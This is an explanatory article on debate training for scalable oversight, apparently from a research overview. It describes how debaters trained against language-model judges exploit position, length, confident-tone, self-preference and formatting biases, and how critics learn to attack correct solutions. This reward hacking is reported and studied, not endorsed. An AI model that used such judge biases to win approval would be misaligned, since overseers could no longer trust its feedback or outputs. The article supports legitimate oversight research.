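# How debaters trained against language-model judges exploit the judges' biases

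## How is a debater trained against a language-model judge?

Debate is a method for training AI systems on questions that their supervisor cannot answer alone. Two copies of a language model argue about an answer, a judge picks a winner, and a training algorithm adjusts the model so that it wins more often. Debate is part of scalable oversight, the study of how a weaker supervisor can give accurate feedback to a stronger system. The original proposal called for human judges. In recent training experiments, the judge has been another language model, often weaker than the debaters.

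### The proposal of 2018

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) describes debate as a game between two agents. Both see a question and each states an answer, which may be the same. They then take turns making short statements, and a human judge decides which agent gave the most true and useful information. The game is zero-sum, so whatever raises one agent's chance of winning lowers the other's.

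"AI Safety via Debate" uses the example of choosing a holiday. One agent answers Alaska, the other Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so the judge leans that way until the first agent objects that the passport will not arrive in time. The second agent replies that expedited service takes only two weeks. If both agents choose their best available moves, the judge can follow this one line of dispute down to a statement small enough to check, without surveying every argument about every destination.

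The hope rests on the paper's central claim, that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If the claim holds, a liar faces an opponent who benefits from exposing the lie, and both agents do best by arguing for the truth as convincingly as they can. A theorem gives the claim some support by showing that, with perfect play, debate can settle any problem in PSPACE (the problems that a computer can solve in a modest amount of memory, however long it takes), even though the judge makes only quick checks. But the theorem assumes a judge chosen to suit the problem, and people and language models aren't chosen that way. Irving and colleagues treat whether the claim holds in any real setting as an empirical question.

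The same paper raises the opposing worry that training a superhuman AI to be convincing "sounds dangerous". Each agent is rewarded for convincing the judge, so telling the truth helps it only to the extent that the truth is persuasive. Irving and colleagues considered rewarding both agents when both act honestly. They rejected this because it requires a definition of honesty in advance, which nobody has, and without one the agents could collude by telling consistent lies. They instead kept the debate competitive and relied on each agent to expose the other's misleading statements.

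For debate to reward the better case, the opponent has to find the flaw in a weak argument and the judge has to recognise it as a flaw. If the judge also gives weight to a confident tone, for example, a debater can win without the better case. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) call this kind of exploitation judge hacking in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, and they regard preventing it as an open challenge.

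### Why the judge is a model

Irving and colleagues saw that people would not have time to judge every debate, and suggested training a model to predict the human verdict. Developers now often skip that step and ask a general-purpose language model for the verdict directly. This is usually called reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), after the older reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare a model's outputs and a reward model learns from their choices. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (Srivastava and Aggarwal, 2025) attributes the change to the cost of human annotation.

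Cost is only one reason to use a language model as the judge. A program can check the final answer to a mathematics problem or run tests on code, but it cannot check whether an essay is well written, whether code will be easy to maintain, or whether open-ended research was worth doing. Brown-Cohen and Kenton, in the Google DeepMind blog post *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, call such tasks fuzzy and argue that nearly all tasks have some fuzzy element. They also say that one attempt at a long task can run to millions of tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes), which no person could grade at the pace of training. They expect today's models to supply the reward for the next generation, while people design the rules of the debate and audit the results.

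### One debate, from question to weight update

In the experiment behind that post, described in a paper also titled *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on mathematics problems, with the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as judge. One player, the proposer, solves the problem, and the other, the critic, argues that the solution is wrong.

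In an invented example far easier than the real questions, the question is how many whole numbers from 1 to 100 are divisible by 2 or by 3. The proposer works in a private scratch space, then writes a visible solution that adds the 50 multiples of 2 to the 33 multiples of 3 and gives 83 as the answer. The critic reads the question and the solution and replies, within a word limit, that this sum counts the 16 multiples of 6 twice and that the answer should be 67. The judge reads the question, the solution and the critique, but not either player's private reasoning.

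A language model can return different verdicts on the same text, so Kenton and colleagues sample the judge eight times and average the verdicts. If six of the eight favour the proposer, the proposer's reward is r = 6/8 = 0.75 and the critic's is 1 − r = 0.25, before any penalties for bad formatting or excess length. Because these two rewards always add up to one, the players have the same opposed incentives as in a zero-sum game.

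In this example the proposer is wrong but still receives three quarters of the maximum reward, because the reward isn't checked against the correct answer. Kenton and colleagues have an answer key for their problems, but in the debate runs they use it only for measurement, because debate is meant for tasks where no key exists. Averaging the votes makes the reward steadier but does not remove a mistake that the judge makes in most of the eight votes.

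Training then updates the debaters' weights, the numbers that determine how probable each continuation of a text is, so that well-rewarded texts become more probable. In this experiment, one model plays both debating roles under different instructions. For each problem, the procedure picks one turn at random, plays the debate once up to that point, samples several versions of the chosen turn, and plays each version through to a verdict. It uses only those versions to update the weights. The judge's weights stay frozen throughout training, so the judge does not adapt as the debaters change.

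After training, the developers keep only the proposer's first answer. Brown-Cohen and Kenton compare the critic to a motivated defence attorney and accept that it may lie as long as the proposer's answers are correct.

### Assigned sides, proposer and critic, and consultancy

Earlier experiments mostly used assigned-side debate, in which the experimenter tells each model which of two answers to defend. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) and *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) both used reading-comprehension questions about short stories. The debaters could read the story, but the judge saw only the passages they quoted. One debater defended the correct answer and the other defended the most tempting wrong one. Each wrote its speech for a round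 without seeing the opponent's speech for that round.

The format guarantees a disagreement and makes the result easy to score. It also breaks a principle of the 2018 proposal, in which both agents choose their own positions and "no one is forced to lie." Irving and colleagues broke this principle themselves in a small pilot with images of digits. They reasoned that if an honest player beats every liar, honesty is the winning strategy and training should find it.

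In a proposer-critic setup, the proposer chooses its own answer, so neither model is assigned a wrong one to defend. The critic is rewarded when the judge rejects that answer, even if it is correct, which gives the critic an incentive to attack correct solutions too. The critic also speaks last unless the designers add a rebuttal.

The baseline for both formats is consultancy, in which a single model argues for an answer and no opponent replies. In the assigned version, the consultant must argue for the wrong answer in half the cases, so a judge that always believed the consultant would be right half the time. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, describe this as a worst-case imitation of RLHF, in which the feedback does not distinguish right answers from wrong ones. They concede that it is probably a weak baseline. The 2026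 experiment uses a fairer one, the same proposer without the critic.

### Three ways to optimise a debater

The method that takes the least compute is best-of-N, which leaves the debater's weights unchanged. The experimenter samples N outputs and keeps the one that the judge scores highest. Khan and colleagues sampled up to 16 outputs and scored them with a separate model prompted to anticipate the judge's preferences. Best-of-N can substitute for training because it also selects for whatever the judge rewards, but it can only select from what the model already writes. If a style of argument appears in one output in a hundred, 16 samples will include it about 15% of the time, whereas training can make the model use it routinely.

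Direct preference optimisation (DPO) does change the weights. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, start from pairs of texts written for the same prompt, a preferred text y_w and a rejected text y_l, and minimise

$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(y_w)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w)}-\log\frac{\pi(y_l)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l)}\right]\right)$$

Here π(y) is the probability that the model in training gives to a text, π_ref(y) is the probability under the model it started from, σ is a function that maps any number into the range from 0 to 1, and β controls how far the model may move from its starting point. Each update makes the preferred text more probable and the rejected text less probable. Arnesen and colleagues pair two speeches for the same side of the same question and score each by the judge's confidence in that side at the end of the debate.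 Ordinary DPO would use only which speech scored higher. Their variant also uses the size of the gap, so a wider gap has a larger effect on the model's weights.

In reinforcement learning the model writes new text, receives a reward for it, changes, and writes again. Shao and colleagues (2024), in *DeepSeekMath*, introduced a version called group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which samples a group of responses to one prompt and compares them with each other. The advantage of response i, meaning how strongly the update favours it, is

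$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r)}{\mathrm{std}(r)}$$

where the mean and the standard deviation run over the group. Suppose that four solutions to one problem earn 0.75, 0.50, 0.50 and 0.25. The mean is 0.50 and the standard deviation about 0.18, so the advantages are +1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. The best-liked solution becomes more probable, the least-liked becomes less so, and the two in the middle exert no pull. As the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains, the advantage depends entirely on how a response compares with its peers from the same prompt. Four wrong solutions would yield the same advantages if they drew the same votes. The 2026 DeepMind experiment used a proprietary algorithm, though its practice of sampling several versions of one turn allows the same kind of comparison.

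### Win rate, accuracy and reward hacking

Win rate is the share of debates in which the judge picks a given debater, and measuring it requires no answer key. In assigned-side debate, some answers are easier to defend than others, so Khan and colleagues average the results of two debates, with the debaters swapping sides for the second. Two copies of the same model split their wins evenly however good they are, so win rate shows progress only against other opponents, such as earlier versions of the model. Experimenters often convert those results into chess-style Elo ratings, in which a 400-point lead corresponds to ten wins for every loss.

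The other measures all require an answer key. Judge accuracy is the share of verdicts that agree with the key, and proposer accuracy is the share of the proposer's answers that do. The false-positive rate is the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts. These can move apart, as an invented run of 100 debates shows, early and late in training:

| | Early: judge accepts | Early: judge rejects | Late: judge accepts | Late: judge rejects |
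|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer right (60) | 48 | 12 | 57 | 3 |
| Answer wrong (40) | 10 | 30 | 30 | 10 |

The proposer's win rate rises from 58% to 87%, while its accuracy stays at 60%. Judge accuracy falls from 78% to 67% and the false-positive rate triples from 25% to 75%, but the run would look successful on a chart of reward alone.

Reward hacking is the general name for this: the measured reward goes up without any improvement in what the reward was meant to measure. Exploitation of a judge is one form of it. To track it, Kenton and colleagues use the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which measures how closely the judge's verdicts follow the key:

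$$\mathrm{MCC} = \frac{TP \times TN - FP \times FN}{\sqrt{N_{\mathrm{accepted}} \times N_{\mathrm{rejected}} \times N_{\mathrm{right}} \times N_{\mathrm{wrong}}}}$$

TP (true positives) is the number of right answers the judge accepts, TN (true negatives) the number of wrong answers it rejects, FP (false positives) the number of wrong answers it accepts, and FN (false negatives) the number of right answers it rejects. The four numbers under the root are the total answers the judge accepts, the total it rejects, the total that are right by the key, and the total that are wrong by the key. A value of 1 means the verdicts agree perfectly with the key, and 0 means they carry no information about it. In the invented run, the coefficient falls from 0.55 to 0.29.

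The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) between the judge's verdicts and the answer key has two advantages over simpler measures. First, when 90 of 100 answers are correct, a judge that accepts nearly everything has an accuracy of about 90% but an MCC near zero. Second, the MCC falls when either wrongful acceptances or wrongful rejections become common enough to weaken the correlation. The false-positive rate would not rise, and might even fall, if a critic persuaded the judge to reject correct answers.

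Kenton and colleagues define reward hacking in their experiment as an MCC that declines over training. This is a reasonable working definition, but it does not identify the cause of the decline. As a proposer improves, its remaining wrong answers tend to come from harder problems, and a judge may miss more of them even if the proposer has not learned to exploit the judge. Someone has to read the debates to determine whether the cause is exploitation or harder problems.

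## Which biases do language-model judges show, and how large are they?

The usual list of judge biases goes back to *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng and colleagues, 2023), which popularised the use of language models as judges. In that study, GPT-4's verdicts agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time. According to the history in *Who Judges Matters* (2026), Zheng and colleagues also found that model judges favoured answers because of their position in the prompt, their length, or the fact that the judge had written them. Later researchers added a preference for a confident tone to the list.

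Researchers can easily show that a judge favours long answers, but this is bias only to the extent that the judge favours them more than they deserve, which is much harder to show. Published figures for the same model differ widely depending on how the researchers handled this problem.

### Position

Position bias is a preference for a text because of where it appears in the judge's prompt. Experimenters isolate it by showing the judge the same two texts twice, in opposite orders. A judge that responds only to the texts picks the same one both times. A change in the verdict is called an order flip.

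The flip rate is the share of pairs whose verdict changes when the two texts swap places. It differs from the judge's overall lean towards one position. Suppose a judge compares 100 pairs in both orders, with no ties, and 20 pairs flip. If it picks the first-shown text both times in ten of those pairs and the second-shown text both times in the other ten, it has no overall lean, yet its verdict depends on the order in a fifth of the pairs. If it picks the first-shown text both times in all 20, that position wins 120 of the 200 verdicts, or 60%.

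Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, measured both quantities in March and April 2026. They express the lean as a distance from an even split, so 0 means no lean and 0.5 means one position always wins. On MT-Bench, a set of open-ended questions with human verdicts on pairs of answers, the lean of their 21 judges ranged from 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.192 for Qwen 3 8B. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.004, GPT-5.4 scored 0.083 and Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.125. They measured flip rates for 16 judges, and the median was 9% on MT-Bench and 17% on JudgeBench, a harder set in which one answer is objectively correct. GPT-4o-mini's flip rate was 13% on MT-Bench and 38% on JudgeBench.

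Position bias seems to be strongest when the two answers are nearly equal in quality, according to earlier work cited in the survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026). Two copies of one model arguing over a moral dilemma could easily produce such a pair. Small judges are also often inconsistent. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) tested three of them on 1,120 pairs of answers and found inconsistent verdicts in 25% of pairs for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, 44% for Qwen3 4B and 76% for Llama 3 8B.

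Even the direction of a judge's position bias can change from one test to another. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), GPT-4o-mini favoured the first-shown answer on 21 of 29 questions. In *BayesJudge* (2026), which used machine-written summaries from the SummEval collection, the same model usually favoured the later text. Of the 329 pairs in which order affected its verdict, it chose the later text in both orders in 273 and the earlier text in both orders in 27. Claude Haiku 4.5 had a lean of only 0.041 in Norman and colleagues' MT-Bench test. On SummEval, order affected its verdict on 908 pairs, and it chose the later text in both orders in 794 of them and the earlier text in both orders in just one. A judge's position bias therefore has to be measured in each new debate format.

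Averaging repeated verdicts from the same judge, as Kenton and colleagues do with eight votes on one transcript, doesn't remove a consistent bias. Qwen 3 8B, the judge with the strongest bias in Norman and colleagues' study, also gave almost perfectly repeatable verdicts, with a test-retest reliability of 0.992.

Measured bias is smaller on an easier test. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) gave five judges pairs of identical answers and found a bias of at most 0.04. But a judge can recognize that two answers are identical and declare a tie, which is harder to do when two debaters make different arguments of similar strength.

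### The confound with quality

The swap test isolates position bias because each text appears in both positions, so its quality cancels out. It can't isolate biases about length, tone or authorship, because these stay with the text when the order changes and may be related to its quality. A longer answer may contain more useful detail, a writer who knows the subject may have less reason to hedge, and a strong model may rate its own answer highly because the answer is good.

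Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*, show exactly where this leaves the experimenter. They use a standard statistical model of pairwise comparisons, in which the probability that the judge prefers the first-shown answer a to the second-shown answer b is

$$\Pr(a \text{ wins}) = \sigma\big(\theta_a - \theta_b + c\,(x_a - x_b) + \kappa\big)$$

Here θ is the quality of an answer, x is 1 if the answer is elaborate and 0 if it is terse, c is the extra credit the judge gives for elaboration, and κ is the judge's bias toward the answer in the first position. As before, σ turns the total into a probability.

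Suppose that κ is zero and an elaborate answer beats a terse one 73% of the time. The total inside the brackets must then be about 1. That total could be entirely a difference in quality, entirely bias, or any mix of the two. Xu and colleagues prove that more comparisons of the same kind cannot determine the split, because adding any amount to the quality of every elaborate answer and subtracting the same amount from c leaves every predicted verdict unchanged. When they increased the number of comparisons 26-fold, the data still carried no information about the split in any of the 48 sets they examined.

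One way to isolate a judge's bias is to write the same content twice, once tersely and once elaborately. Both versions have the same quality, θ, so it cancels when they are compared and leaves only the bias, c. The same method works for tone, with a hedged and a confident version. It doesn't work for authorship, since a text has only one author, so researchers keep the text fixed and change the judge.

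Another way to measure a judge's bias is to compare its verdicts with people's. LLMBar is a set of answer pairs with human verdicts, and some of its subsets deliberately make the worse answer look attractive. In one of those subsets, Xu and colleagues found that GPT-4o-mini chose the longer answer 40% of the time, while the human verdict favoured it only 13% of the time. On LLMBar's ordinary pairs, the figures were 55% for GPT-4o-mini and 56% for the human verdicts. A preference for longer answers that seems harmless on ordinary pairs can therefore produce many errors when the worse answers are made to look attractive.

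### Length

Length bias, or verbosity bias, is a preference for longer texts when the extra words add nothing. Soumik tested for it with 50 pairs of answers. In each pair, one answer was an expansion of the other, about 2.8 times as long and meant to add no new facts, so the right verdict was always a tie. The score is the share of verdicts for the longer version minus the share for the shorter one. For example, a judge that never declared a tie would score +0.44 if it chose the longer version 72% of the time.

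Norman and colleagues included the same five models but measured length bias as the correlation between the difference in length and the verdict on ordinary MT-Bench pairs. The two methods give very different results.

| Judge | Correlation of length with verdict (Norman and colleagues) | Preference for the expanded version (Soumik) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.001 | +0.44 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.003 | +0.40 |
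| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.001 | +0.24 |
| GPT-4o | 0.003 | −0.04 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.004 | −0.12 |

Norman and colleagues found that all 21 of their judges stayed below 0.011, and they conclude that length is a much smaller problem than it was in 2023. They caution that they used only one prompt and one measure. Their correlation also doesn't control for quality, so it could fail to show a preference for longer answers if those answers were often worse. Soumik's figures are more relevant to debate, where the important question is how the judge responds to extra words that add no content. But they come from only 50 pairs, and Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote all the expansions.

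Soumik also checked that the judges would prefer a longer answer when it was better. He cut 25 comprehensive answers to about 40% of their length, and all five judges preferred the complete version 88% to 100% of the time. So Llama 3.3 70B and the two Gemini models favour longer answers when the extra length helps, but also when it doesn't.

These judges may reward apparent substance rather than raw length. Xu and colleagues built answers from a bank of true and false statements, and gave some of them extra clauses that sounded authoritative but had no content. GPT-4o-mini preferred the elaborated version in every pair with equal content, yet judges marked answers down when the extra words were obvious filler. The study's estimated credit for elaboration was +1.78 for Llama 3.1 8B, +1.32 for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and +0.98 for GPT-4o-mini, against +0.14 for GPT-5.1, +0.05 for Claude Opus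 4.8 and −0.50 for Claude Haiku 4.5. These estimates are useful for comparing judges but not as absolute sizes, and those for the newest models rest on between one and three sets of answers.

People also prefer longer answers. In *MTalk-Bench* (2025), a test of spoken dialogue, model judges showed a length preference of 17.3% and human judges 12.9%. Neither figure is adjusted for answer quality, but the comparison suggests that people share most of the models' preference in this test.

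### Confident tone

A judge has a confidence bias if it gives more credit to a claim stated firmly than to the same claim stated with hedges. *I Think, Therefore I Am Under-Qualified?* (2025) tested for this by rewriting job-interview answers both ways while keeping the technical content identical. Llama 70B found at least a basic understanding in 7 of 11 confident answers. It described five confident answers as showing exceptional competence or deep knowledge of the subject, and no hedged answers as showing clear understanding. OLMoE, a smaller open model, said two hedged answers showed a strong grasp of the material and five confident ones showed deep knowledge. The sample is tiny, but the gap is hard to explain by anything except tone.

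*Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) measured how far verdicts moved towards one of two candidate answers when researchers made it more assertive. With an ordinary judging prompt, the probability of a verdict for that answer rose by 4 to 11 percentage points, depending on the model. That is small compared with the length preferences in Soumik's test, but it would still be enough to decide an evenly matched debate fairly often.

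The studies reviewed in *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) also found that judges penalised expressions of uncertainty and gave higher scores to answers that appealed to authority, even when the prompt warned against such appeals. *The Judge Can Debias Itself* (2026) tests the effect of authority more strictly. It adds invented citations, institutional references and scholarly jargon to answers known to be wrong, so a judge persuaded by these additions has made an outright error.

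Tone is also confounded with accuracy, because honest and well-informed writers hedge where they are less sure. A judge that gives some weight to tone may therefore do better on their texts than one that ignores it. The rewriting test removes this confound from the experiment, but it remains when a judge reads ordinary texts. The experiments show that the judge gives the same credit to confidence added afterwards, which a debater can always add.

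### The judge's own style

Self-preference is a judge's tendency to rate its own outputs above others of the same quality. How often a judge picks its own answer is weak evidence of this bias, since a strong model may write the best answer and recognise that it is the best.

Better measures hold the answer fixed. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) takes the score that a judge gives its own answer and subtracts a reference score that stands for the answer's true quality. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, uses ranks and other judges in place of a reference score. For a judge j and a question q, the bias is

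$$D_{jq} = \text{average rank from outside judges} - \text{rank from judge } j$$

where both ranks are for j's own answer. If the outside judges place it third on average and j places it second, D is +1. A good writer gets no penalty for being good, and a poor one can still show self-preference. The weak point is the outside judges. *Who Judges Matters* cites evidence that judges favour models which behave like themselves, so a panel of similar models may share the bias it is supposed to reveal.

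*Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) points out that a judge can appear to prefer its own answers when it simply cannot tell that they are wrong. A judge that cannot solve a problem will tend to write a wrong answer and then miss the mistake when grading it, but it might be fooled just as often by another model's wrong answer. The researchers therefore subtract the rate at which the judge votes for a comparable model's wrong answers on the same questions. For example, if a judge hypothetically voted for its own wrong answers 40% of the time and for the other model's 35% of the time, only the remaining five percentage points would count as self-preference.

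Some self-preference is deserved because the preferred outputs really are better. *Who Judges Matters* describes earlier work that used tasks with checkable answers to separate this from harmful self-preference. Judges also did not consistently prefer answers from their own model family when Soumik showed them 50 pairs, each with one answer by Gemini and one by Claude. Of the four biases, self-preference has the least certain size, because the figure depends so much on which baseline the researchers subtract.

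Self-preference may also stem from perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is under a model. According to this explanation, which *Who Judges Matters* cites, a judge favours predictable wording, whoever wrote it. That includes the judge's own outputs and those of similar models.

The largest bias Soumik found was a preference for markdown formatting. He gave five judges the same content as plain prose and as markdown, with the headings and bullet points that chat models commonly produce. On the same scale as his length test, the preference for markdown was +0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, +0.72 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, +0.68 for Claude Sonnet 4, +0.40 for Llama 3.3 70B and +0.10 for GPT-4o. In a small check of 30 pairs, two human annotators chose markdown 57% of the time, while four of the five judges chose it 73% to 97% of the time.

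### When the texts are debate speeches

Most of these measurements come from judges comparing pairs of answers to ordinary questions. A debate transcript is longer, and the debaters are trying to influence the verdict. The most detailed checks on judges in debates come from Khan and colleagues, whose debaters argued about short stories that the judge could not read.

Researchers had each debate judged twice, with the debaters' positions swapped the second time. GPT-3.5-Turbo showed the largest position bias, while GPT-4-Turbo's was similar to that of human judges on debates. The researchers had expected GPT-4-Turbo to be close to 50% confident whenever the swap reversed its decision. Its confidence fell on average, but they counted 25% of cases in which it reversed its decision and was still more than 98% confident. A judge's stated confidence is therefore a poor guide to whether the order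 decided the outcome. An earlier version of the model, not yet trained to be an assistant, had such a strong position bias that it always chose answer A.

Khan and colleagues told Claude 2.1 and GPT-4-Turbo debaters to write arguments of 100, 200 or 300 words and ran a tournament over 291 questions, with GPT-4-Turbo as the judge. The debaters' Elo ratings rose with the word limit. Khan and colleagues interpret this as a bias towards length and say that the judges favoured longer arguments even when they were worse. The tournament alone can't establish that, because the judge had no access to the story and a longer argument could give it more evidence through extra quotations. Khan and colleagues acknowledge that length and argument quality are difficult to separate, and they resorted to strict word limits.

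They also checked whether judges favor debaters built on the judge's own base model. Changing the judge changed the ranking of some of their 20 debaters, but they saw "no clear sign" of this self-preference. The check did not control for the quality of the arguments, so it does not rule out the bias. In self-play, both debaters are copies of one model, so the judge's model family gives neither an advantage over the other.

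Khan and colleagues also found that model judges rated a Claude 2.1 debater 139 Elo points above a GPT-3.5 debater, while human judges' results were very similar for debates from the two models. They infer that humans and language models differ in what persuades them. The model judges also sometimes believed quotations that the system had marked as unverified, despite instructions not to trust them.

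Debates also add biases that don't arise when a judge compares a pair of answers, such as bias from the names of the sides. *Debate-to-Detect* (2025), a system that uses debate to detect misinformation, cites earlier findings that models favour the side that speaks first or has the more positive label. In *An Empirical Analysis on Large Language Models in Debate Evaluation* (2024), GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 persistently favoured whichever candidate the prompt presented second, which the researchers attributed to the prompt's design. These results are compatible because a judge can have one preference about the order in which the debaters spoke and another about the order in which the prompt lists the candidates.

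A preference for the last speaker is especially hard to test when one debater criticises the other's solution. Khan and colleagues' debaters write their speeches simultaneously, so the experimenter can swap the order. A critic's speech responds to an existing solution, so the debate would make no sense with the order swapped. If the critic wins too often, the judge may favour whoever speaks last, or the critic may have gained a fair advantage by answering every point without facing a reply. With an answer key, the experimenter can measure how often the judge rejects correct solutions after hearing a critic, but can't tell whether the speaking order is the reason.

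Going back to human judges would not remove order effects, because people show them too. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026), human judges were right 63% of the time when the side with the correct answer spoke first and 41% of the time when it spoke second. In the 72 judgments where the experimenters had not planted any other bias, the figures were 75% and 32%.

In *Debatable Intelligence* (2025), 23 models rated 631 debate speeches one at a time. About 15 people had also rated each speech. The strong models gave lower scores than the human raters but ranked the speeches in a similar order. They also rated speeches by GPT-4.1 above those of human experts. GPT-4.1 may have written better speeches, or the models may have preferred prose that resembled their own, but we can't tell which from their scores. Rating speeches one at a time also provides little evidence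 about how a judge weighs an argument against a rebuttal.

### Stronger judges and reasoning judges

Stronger judges show less of some biases. In Xu and colleagues' experiment, the credit for elaboration was largest among cheap judges and close to zero for most frontier models. But Gemini 2.5 Pro, which appeared nearly neutral in that experiment based on one set of answers, had the second-largest length preference in Soumik's test. Claude Sonnet 4, a frontier model when it was released, had no preference for length but a very strong one for markdown. Soumik also cites work by Yang and colleagues finding that self-preference is not strongly related to a judge's capability.

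Position bias isn't consistently smaller in frontier models either. In Norman and colleagues' study, frontier judges generally leaned less toward one position than small ones did, and Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro flipped their verdicts less often on the hard benchmark than on the easy one. But GPT-5.4 leaned more than GPT-4o-mini on MT-Bench (0.083 against 0.047). Xu and colleagues estimate a position term of +1.36 for Claude Opus 4.8, from a single set of answers. If that held generally, the model would pick the first-shown of two equally good answers about 80% of the time. It still identified the five best answers perfectly because they were clearly better than the rest, but a bias of that size could do visible harm when candidates are close in quality.

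To keep their judges comparable, Norman and colleagues switched off reasoning, the chain of thought that some models write before they answer, so their results don't show whether it reduces bias. Two other papers found that it helps. In *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025), reasoning raised a judge's consistency under a length manipulation from 73.9 to 83.5, and helped against every other bias tested. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o4-mini were less susceptible to bias than judges without such reasoning. It also reports that length and position biases persisted across judges, and that accurate judges were not necessarily robust.

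Two results go against the trend. In *Assessing Judging Bias in Large Reasoning Models* (2025), researchers falsely told judges that most people preferred the wrong answer. Reasoning models resisted this pressure no better than ordinary models on questions of human preference, though they had some advantage on questions of fact. DeepSeek-R1 often began its reasoning with an independent assessment, then gradually came round to the supposed majority view. In *Faithful or Fabricated?*, a chain-of-thought prompt made judges more sensitive to an assertive tone, with shifts of 8 to 14 points instead of 4 to 11.

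The judges that matter most for debate training are often the weaker ones. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, the judge in Kenton and colleagues' debate experiment, gave inconsistent verdicts on a quarter of pairs when the order of the answers was swapped in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* It also had one of the largest credits for elaboration in Xu and colleagues' table. Both studies asked it to compare two answers, whereas the debate experiment had it assess a single solution alongside a critique, so its biases there may be larger or smaller.

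## How does training turn a judge's bias into a debater's habit?

A debater can learn to exploit a judge's bias without knowing that the bias exists or intending to mislead anyone. If the judge tends to give higher scores to more emphatic versions of a speech, training makes the debater more emphatic.

### Selection without intent

As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose that a judge gives every answer a reward of 0.2, adds 0.4 if the answer is correct and adds 0.3 if it is emphatic. At the start of training, one sample in eight is correct, half are emphatic, and the two features are independent. Sixteen typical samples then look like this:

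| Kind of answer | Samples | Reward | Distance from the mean (0.4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong and plain | 7 | 0.2 | −0.2 |
| Wrong and emphatic | 7 | 0.5 | +0.1 |
| Correct and plain | 1 | 0.6 | +0.2 |
| Correct and emphatic | 1 | 0.9 | +0.5 |

The seven wrong but emphatic answers score above the mean, so training makes them more probable. If features are independent, training initially strengthens each one in proportion to its effect on the reward multiplied by p(1 − p), where p is the share of samples that have it. Correctness adds 0.4 to the reward and appears in 1/8 of the samples, which gives 0.4 × 1/8 × 7/8, or about 0.044. Emphasis adds 0.3 and appears in half of them, which gives 0.3 × 1/2 × 1/2, or 0.075. The model therefore learns emphasis faster at first, although the judge rewards correctness more.

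The factor p(1 − p) measures how much the samples vary. It is largest when half of them have the feature and zero when all or none do. If a question is so hard that no sample is correct, training can't reinforce a correct answer, but the push towards emphasis is still 0.075.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove a general version of this rule. They were studying sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with a user's false belief, but the proof covers any feature that a response either has or lacks. For a small amount of optimisation η, the share of responses with the feature changes by about

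$$\Delta p \approx \eta\; p(1-p)\,\big(\bar r_{\text{with}} - \bar r_{\text{without}}\big)$$

where the last bracket is the gap in average reward between the starting model's responses with the feature and those without it. Nothing in the formula refers to what the model intends. Shapira and colleagues conclude that optimisation can amplify a bias in the reward but does not create it, and they prove a parallel result for best-of-N. They also show that under heavy optimisation a few responses with very high rewards can outweigh the average. A trick that usually fails could then spread because it occasionally wins outright.

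In the same idealised model, tone's lead in the worked example is temporary. The push towards correctness grows as correct answers become more common, and it overtakes the push towards emphasis once about 23% of answers are correct and 63% are emphatic. But this assumes training can make correct answers more common as easily as emphatic ones. A debater can use much the same emphatic tone on every question but has to solve each problem separately. Kenton and colleagues found that skill at fooling the judge carried over to new problems more easily than mathematical skill did.

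Their experiment also shows that a debater's instructions matter little when training rewards different behavior. Some critics were prompted to confirm correct solutions, and others to present the strongest evidence against the solution. After training, both kinds of critic nitpicked in the same adversarial way.

Best-of-N selection, which does not change the model's weights, provides further evidence that training selects behavior the model already has. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026), which examines faulty automatic tests for code, cites experiments by Zhou in which self-play against a model judge with no reference answer inflated the scores. Best-of-N selection reproduced the inflation, so the starting model must already have been writing some of the outputs that the judge overrated.

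### Over-optimisation

Researchers had often seen a model's real performance fall while its measured reward rose, but human verdicts were too expensive to study this in detail. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. They treated its score as true quality and trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to imitate its preferences. They then optimised a language model against one of the smaller models. The true score rose to a peak and then fell, while the smaller model's score kept rising.

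For best-of-N and for reinforcement learning, the gain in true score followed these curves:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}N}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

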